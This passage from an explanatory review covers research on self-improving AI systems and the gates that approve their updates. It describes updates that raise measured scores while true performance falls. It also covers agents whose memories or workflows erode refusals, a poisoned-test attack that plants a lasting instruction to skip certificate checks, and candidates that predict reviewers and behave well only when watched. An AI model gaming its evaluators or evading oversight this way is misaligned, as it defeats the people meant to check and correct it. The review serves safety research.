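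The theorem also does not establish how often a gate will fail. A gate could be right about every planner anyone is likely to write and wrong only about strange programs that contain a copy of the gate. A planner that cannot run or predict the gate cannot carry out the trick. This protection weakens as systems learn from past verdicts, because a system that can roughly predict what a reviewer will approve can design its candidates accordingly.

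Designers can restore the guarantees by setting limits. Suppose the measured score counts only answers that arrive within a fixed number of steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, with a time limit for producing each one. The gate can then run every proposal and return the first that beats the incumbent. It will find an improvement in the measured score if the list contains one, and it will never return a proposal that isn't an improvement. The trick no longer works because the candidate would have to run the whole gate, which takes longer than the candidate's time limit, so it would score 0.

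An exact guarantee for a warehouse robot requires more assumptions. Moser and colleagues assume a finite number of possible actions and observations, a fixed number of steps, and a program that gives the exact probability of each observation. Such a program would again require a description of the warehouse that nobody can supply. Even with that description, the guarantee would cover only the measured score.

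### Better on the test, worse at the job

Moser and colleagues also construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time and the true score falls every time. In a small version, the robot handles six kinds of order. The gate's test gives the planner one minute to find a route for each kind, but the owners don't mind waiting longer. The first planner finds a good route for all six but takes two minutes for each. Each update then lets the planner find a route for one more kind within the minute, but leaves it unable to find a good route for another.

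| Version | Good route within a minute | Good route, but slower | No good route | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

None of these planners deceives the gate, and the results don't depend on luck, because the test covers all six kinds of order. A statistical gate with a tiny error budget would approve all three updates because each one improves the measured score. By version 3 the two scores agree, so an audit of the latest planner would find nothing wrong with the test, although the robot can do only half of what it could at the start.

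Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the test with a longer limit. With three minutes per route, version 1 would score 5 and version 0 would score 6, so the loss would show at once. This works only if the longer limit is long enough and the owners have kept an old version for comparison. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests. The example also doesn't show how often real updates improve one ability while weakening another.

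### What agents lose as they improve

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence on this question from real systems. It distinguishes three claims: that an update meets the system's requirements, that later versions still meet them, and that a revised method of improvement keeps producing acceptable updates. Most of the experiments concern the first two.

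*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest set of experiments. It uses "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that leads to unintended and harmful results. The experiments covered changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it carries out the steps of a task). In most of them, the agent was trying to get better at ordinary tasks, and its score did not reward staying safe.

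One coding agent summarised lessons from its past attempts at SWE-bench tasks and used them in later ones, while its language model stayed the same. After three rounds, Shao and colleagues asked it to write harmful programs. In another experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for programming exercises. The final workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one, but it tended to prefer the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that could be the most dangerous one. The table also shows the results after the researchers added a short warning to the prompt.

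| What changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Carried out successfully | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Carried out successfully | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first agent was warned to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. The warning restored about a quarter of the lost refusals, so a reminder alone is a weak remedy.

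An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, a service agent behaved well until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its behaviour on the test questions suddenly got much worse at round 60. In a larger test with 40 cases and seven language models, agents given memories acted against the interests of customers or owners in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without them. The researchers wrote these memories, so the test shows that such memories can mislead an agent but not how often an agent would collect them on its own.

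Changes to the model reduced safety more slowly. Shao and colleagues trained two models that set themselves coding tasks and learned from solving them. They measured safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline. Safety also fell in models whose self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

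The results for tools are harder to interpret because they show that the agents were careless, but not that self-improvement had made them more careless. Eight models each faced 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for a harmless first task could be dangerous in the second, and on average they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the pairs. In a separate test, agents had to decide whether to adopt public software that contained hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time, or 69.0% when the prompt told it to assess safety first.

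### Measuring drift

A system could also watch for gradual change in its own behaviour. *SAHOO* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small language model. The model revised its answers to 189 programming, mathematics and factual questions for up to 20 cycles, using prompts built from feedback on its previous answers.

After each cycle, the researchers calculated a "goal drift index", which compares the current answers with the first ones. It is a weighted average of changes in meaning (38%), in the overall distribution of answers (29%), in format (21%) and in vocabulary (12%). Their system stops if the index passes a threshold (0.44 in the experiment), if an answer breaks all of its explicit rules, or if the model seems likely to lose earlier gains.

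Quality scores rose by 18.3% for programming and 16.8% for mathematics, with no rule violations. For factual questions, the score rose by only 3.8%, and there were 170 violations. The model made something up in 91 of them and was overconfident in 48. The average index stayed below 0.44 for all three kinds of question, but it tended to rise over the cycles on 68 of the 189 tasks.

The index is a doubtful measure of whether a goal has changed. Two answers with unrelated meanings get 0.5 on the scale for meaning, which adds only 0.19 to the index. The meaning of an answer could therefore change completely while the index stayed well below the threshold, if the format, vocabulary and overall distribution changed little. Correcting a mistake also counts as drift. Sahoo and colleagues point out that if the first answers already reflect a bad goal, the index will show no problem as long as the model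 keeps it.

How much the safeguards helped is also unclear. Sahoo and colleagues expect that a system without them would drift more, but they compare the two only implicitly. They also give two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks on which the model settled before the last cycle. The experiment shows that answers can shift over repeated revisions, but it is weak evidence that this index can keep the shift safe.

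### When the test changes too

The measured score becomes even less reliable if the system can revise the test. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026) studied agents whose skills developed together with the measures used to judge them. Pu and colleagues report that when they removed the fixed reference points for judging, a measure of report quality began to pass almost every report. A separate score of the agent's skill improved, so the reports had not necessarily got worse. But a gate that relied on this measure would accept nearly any change, good or bad.

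A faulty test can also do damage that remains after someone fixes the test. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes an attack on Hyperagents, the system whose agents can edit their own method of improvement. The attackers added test tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has confirmed. The improving agent responded by adding a permanent instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after further rounds on clean tests.

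### Why a known failure can continue

A failure can persist after it is found. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens after new tests reveal that a program has become unsafe.

The warehouse robot could run into the same problem. Its original planner checks whether an aisle is open every time the robot is about to enter. A faster planner saves the result and reuses it until the aisle map's version number changes, and it passes every test. Later, a cleaning firm gets permission to close aisles without changing the map. The faster planner then sends the robot into closed aisles, which the original would have avoided.

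In the experiments, language models repeatedly edited small programs that had to respect permissions, trying to reduce the computation they needed. Every program had to pass a full set of tests. After four rounds, the researchers introduced a new way for permissions to change. Of 24 programs written by GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were unsafe under the new conditions, although they had passed all the original tests. The unedited programs remained correct. When the models kept editing the latest program, they soon repaired the fault.

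Programs chosen from an archive by their old scores did much worse. The experiment covered 48 separate series of 60 edits each, using components from the Darwin Gödel Machine and a similar system. In 22 of them, the system kept choosing an unsafe program because it had scored high on the old tests, even though the archive also contained a correct one. To count as fully correct, a program also had to complete all the work it was allowed to do. The table compares these results with those of a system that retested the archive under the new conditions.

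| Scores used | Unsafe on the main tests | Fully correct on the main tests | Unsafe on independent tests | Fully correct on independent tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 22 of 48 | 7 of 48 | 25 of 48 | 6 of 48 |
| Refreshed | 0 of 48 | 48 of 48 | 3 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

Refreshing the scores solved most of the problem and did not require inventing a better program. The independent tests, which combined events in new ways and were not used to choose the programs, revealed faults that the refreshed scores had missed.

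A failure can also persist because of how the gate handles a rejection. Many gates, including the Statistical Gödel Machine's, keep the incumbent if the candidate fails. This is safe only while the incumbent is safe. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same 42 faulty programs to repair. In 6 cases for the first model and 8 for the second, every proposed repair failed the tests. In all of these cases, keeping the incumbent left an unsafe program running, while going back to the original program restored safety.

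The original was also a better starting point for repairs than the faulty version, although the advantage varied between models. A system can go back to an older version and still keep some improvements. In the main experiment, systems that fully tested each program, or returned to an older version that passed the current tests, ended with correct programs that cost over 43% less to run, not counting the cost of testing.

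An old version is not always safe, because it may depend on conditions that no longer hold. In one experiment, a change in the rules made every stored program incorrect, and the only safe choice was to stop until a repair passed. A warehouse robot can usually wait, but some systems can't stop without causing harm.

Zhang and colleagues gave every system the new rules and tests as soon as conditions changed. In a real warehouse, someone would first have to notice that the cleaning firm could now close aisles. The experiments also cover repeated changes to a program, but not to the language models that edited it.

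### Extra checks, hidden tests and human review

A separate safety check is the most direct remedy for the losses that Shao and colleagues found. They suggest scanning each new tool for weaknesses and checking it again before use in a new setting, but did not test this. Better tests can also help a good deal. Pu and colleagues describe a method that searches for tests likely to catch unwanted changes in a coding agent. Its tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's own tests, but still missed two-fifths of them. The new tests wrongly rejected 4.0% of the harmless revisions.

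A safety check that counts only harm can also distort behaviour. In another experiment in the survey, a web agent that remembered examples of refusals took fewer unsafe actions but also refused more legitimate requests. The permission experiments avoid this by also requiring programs to do their permitted work. This requirement is fairly easy to define for permissions, but Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that many ethical requirements are hard to write as explicit rules.

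Hiding the tests makes it harder for a system to design candidates around them. According to Moser and colleagues, this protects against one way of cheating but doesn't repair the gate, since a candidate that defeats it still exists. Each verdict reveals something about the gate, and twenty answers of "accept" or "reject" could in principle distinguish about a million possible gates. Using fresh tests limits what the system can learn, but it doesn't help if all the tests miss the same problem. In the example with six kinds of order, any number of fresh orders would give the same misleading result as long as the limit stayed at one minute.

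Moser and colleagues' theorem covers only gates that are programs, so it doesn't apply to human review. But a candidate that could predict a reviewer's verdict could still make that verdict wrong, as it could with a program, by behaving badly after approval and well after rejection. Sahoo and colleagues add that people's standards may drift too, that people can check only a limited amount, and that oversight may fail against a very capable or deceptive system.

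People still have to decide whether a change in the standard is legitimate. If the robot starts to put returns ahead of deliveries, its evaluator cannot show whether the owners wanted this or the goal has drifted. Pu and colleagues therefore want records that separate changes people authorised from changes the system made by itself. When the owners approve a new standard, the old scores no longer apply, so they need to retest the current planner and any version they might want to restore.
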